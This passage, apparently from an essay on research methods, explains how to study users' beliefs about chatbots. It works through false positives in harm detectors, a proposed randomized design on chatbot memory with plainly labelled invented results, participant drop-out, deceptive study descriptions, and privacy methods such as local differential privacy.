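Even if one change predicts a later one in the same person, the first still may not have caused the second. Rohrer and Murayama (2023), in *These are not the effects you are looking for*, use the example of a party, which might make someone talkative at once and happier over several days. Talkativeness would then predict later happiness without causing it. A chatbot update could create the same pattern. If the new version is warmer, users may notice on the first day and believe that it cares. If it is also more accurate, they may take a week to notice and then trust it more. The belief would predict the later trust, although the update caused both.

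The interval between measurements also affects which effects a study can detect. If believing that a chatbot cares makes a user accept its advice a minute later, a weekly questionnaire will probably miss the effect. But asking users every few minutes could annoy them or change how they answer.

Random assignment deals with these hidden causes better than any formula. Rohrer and Murayama point out that an experiment can estimate an average causal effect even if researchers measure each person only once. It can't show the effect on a particular user such as Marta. Changing one belief also often changes others. For example, an advertisement that presents a chatbot as a companion might affect beliefs about both its memory and its intentions.

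### Why most flags can be wrong

Coded conversations could also help identify users who need support. Suppose a harm affects 100 of 10,000 users, and a detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not affected | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags, or 14%, are right. The detector wrongly flags a small share of unaffected users, but they outnumber affected users 99 to 1. For half the flags to be right, a detector that still caught 80 affected users could wrongly flag only 80 of the 9,900 unaffected users, or about 0.8%. In a clinic where 10% of patients are affected, about 64% of the original detector's flags would be right.

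Checking the same users repeatedly produces more false flags. If unaffected users each had an independent 5% chance of a false flag every week, about 40% of them would have at least one after ten weeks. In practice, the same talkative or joking users would probably be flagged again and again, so the false flags would fall on fewer people. Nguyen and colleagues recommend responding to recurring and combined patterns instead of isolated signals. This should help when false flags are random, but not when they come from the way a user normally talks.

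A second check can help if it uses different evidence. Suppose a short questionnaire has the same error rates as the detector, and its errors are independent of the detector's. If all 575 flagged users took it, it would confirm 64 of the 80 true cases and about 25 of the 495 false ones. About 72% of the remaining flags would be correct, but the two checks together would miss 36 of the 100 affected users.

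The detector can still be useful for estimating how common a harm is. Researchers can correct the share of flagged users for the known error rates:

true share = (share flagged − false-flag rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-flag rate)

In this case, the calculation gives (0.0575 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.01, the correct 1%. But the result is very sensitive to the error rates. If the researchers thought the false-flag rate was 5.5%, they would estimate only 0.3%. Changes over time are also hard to detect. If the harm doubled to 2% of users, the share flagged would rise only from 5.75% to 6.5%, and a change in how people joke with chatbots could easily have the same effect.

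### A proposed study

The following proposed design, which no one has carried out, would separate the effects of a real memory feature from the effects of believing in one. Researchers would randomly assign people to five groups. The last column contains invented results for overtrust, measured as expected minus actual accuracy.

| Memory feature | What participants hear about it | Invented overtrust |
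|---|---|---|
| On | It remembers earlier sessions | 16 points |
| On | It starts afresh each time | 11 points |
| Off | It remembers earlier sessions | 13 points |
| Off | It starts afresh each time | 8 points |
| No AI | They write about the same topics in a diary | Not measured during the study |

In these results, real memory adds 3 points on average, and telling participants that the chatbot remembers adds 5. A study that only switched memory on and off, and told participants the truth about it, would find scores of 16 and 8 but couldn't separate the two causes of the 8-point difference.

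The way a chatbot is described probably affects what people believe about it, as the video experiments in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* suggest. Over several weeks, though, experience with the chatbot may matter more than the description. Participants who expect it to remember earlier conversations will notice when it doesn't, and those who expect it to start afresh may notice when it mentions something they told it before. Repeating the perceived-memory test every two weeks would show how long participants believe a false description and which kind of experience corrects that belief.

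Participants would use the chatbot three times a week for eight weeks. They would answer the main questions after the first session, to detect any early peak, and then once a week. Unlike the paperclip task, the overtrust questions should concern the subject participants discuss with the chatbot. The researchers would contact everyone again two, six and twelve weeks after use ended, because a belief that disappears within two weeks is less worrying than one that carries over to the next chatbot a person uses.

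The diary group would show how comfort with asking friends for advice changes without a chatbot. At the end, all five groups could also judge the same set of answers from an unfamiliar chatbot. Participants will probably use other AI systems during the study, so the researchers should record that use. Akbulut and colleagues did, and their results held after they adjusted for it.

They planned for 380 people in each group, which gives at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations. With five groups, 1,900 people would need to finish the study. That should be enough to detect ordinary changes in belief but not rare harms. If a harm affects one user in 1,000, there would be only about two cases on average among the 1,900 people.

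### Drop-out and changing models

When participants drop out of a study, beliefs can appear to change. Suppose 80 participants rate their trust in a chatbot as 5 and 20 rate it as 2, for an average of 4.4. If the 20 leave, the average rises to 5.0 although nobody trusts the chatbot more. A growth model avoids this error because it estimates each person's change over time, which is zero in this example. It is less accurate if people leave just as their trust begins to fall, because their lower ratings are never recorded.

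In the five-day trial by Akbulut and colleagues, drop-out rates were similar in all three groups. That is reassuring, but people might still leave one group because the chatbot bores them and another because it upsets them. An eight-week study will probably lose more people than that trial did, and it should offer a small payment to anyone who drops out and answers a few last questions.

Changes to the software could also distort the results. If all participants start on the same day and the company updates the model in week three, researchers can't separate the effect of the update from that of three weeks' use. They could avoid this by running a fixed version of a model on their own computers. If they have to study a commercial product, they should record the version whenever possible and have participants start in different weeks, so that an update reaches some in their first week and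 others in their sixth.

### Misleading participants

The study would give two of the proposed groups a false description of the chatbot's memory. The danger is greater for people who are told that the chatbot starts afresh when it actually has memory, because they may reveal things they don't want it to use later. The consent form should therefore disclose that the researchers keep every conversation and that some descriptions of the chatbot may be inaccurate until the study ends. This warning would make participants more suspicious and probably weaken the effect of the false description, but that seems an acceptable trade-off. People who are wrongly told that the chatbot remembers may rely on it to recall what they said, so the study should exclude topics such as medicines and allergies, where a forgotten fact could hurt someone.

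An alternative that doesn't deceive participants would explain the memory feature accurately to some people and leave others to guess. It couldn't separate the effects of belief from those of real memory as cleanly, but it would show whether a good explanation prevents mistakes, which is more useful to a company designing one. The design is also much easier to justify.

Researchers also have to decide when to tell participants the truth. Waiting until the follow-up ends leaves people with a false belief for another twelve weeks, but if researchers explain everything when use ends, the follow-up measures the effects of both the explanation and the chatbot. The earlier date is better, because the follow-up can then show whether the belief survives correction. Akbulut and colleagues debriefed everyone, including people who had dropped out. They also offered to delete participants' data, and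 one person accepted.

A pilot study can reveal dangers in the chatbot. In a two-day trial with 119 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that their chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional, and they changed its instructions before the main study. During an eight-week study, someone should keep checking for this and have the authority to stop the study.

### Privacy

Measuring these beliefs requires intimate data. The perceived-memory test involves reading what a chatbot has stored about someone, and conversations often contain details about spouses, children and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the privacy risk by using models on their own computers to analyse donated chats and by paraphrasing the quotations they published. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets people change what they share as a study goes on. Participants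 might want this if their later conversations are more personal than the ones they first agreed to share. People may also write less openly when they know researchers will read their messages, so stronger privacy protections could make the data more accurate.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest local differential privacy, which adds random errors to users' data before it leaves their devices. Suppose a program on each phone checks whether the user's messages show a certain sign, then reports the true answer 75% of the time and the opposite answer 25% of the time. If 10% of users show the sign, about 30% of the reports will be "yes" (7.5% from users who show it and 22.5% from those who don't). Researchers can estimate the true share by subtracting 25% from the share of "yes" reports and dividing by 0.5. They can therefore use the method to study whether a belief is becoming more common,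 but not to identify which users need help, because any one report may be false.
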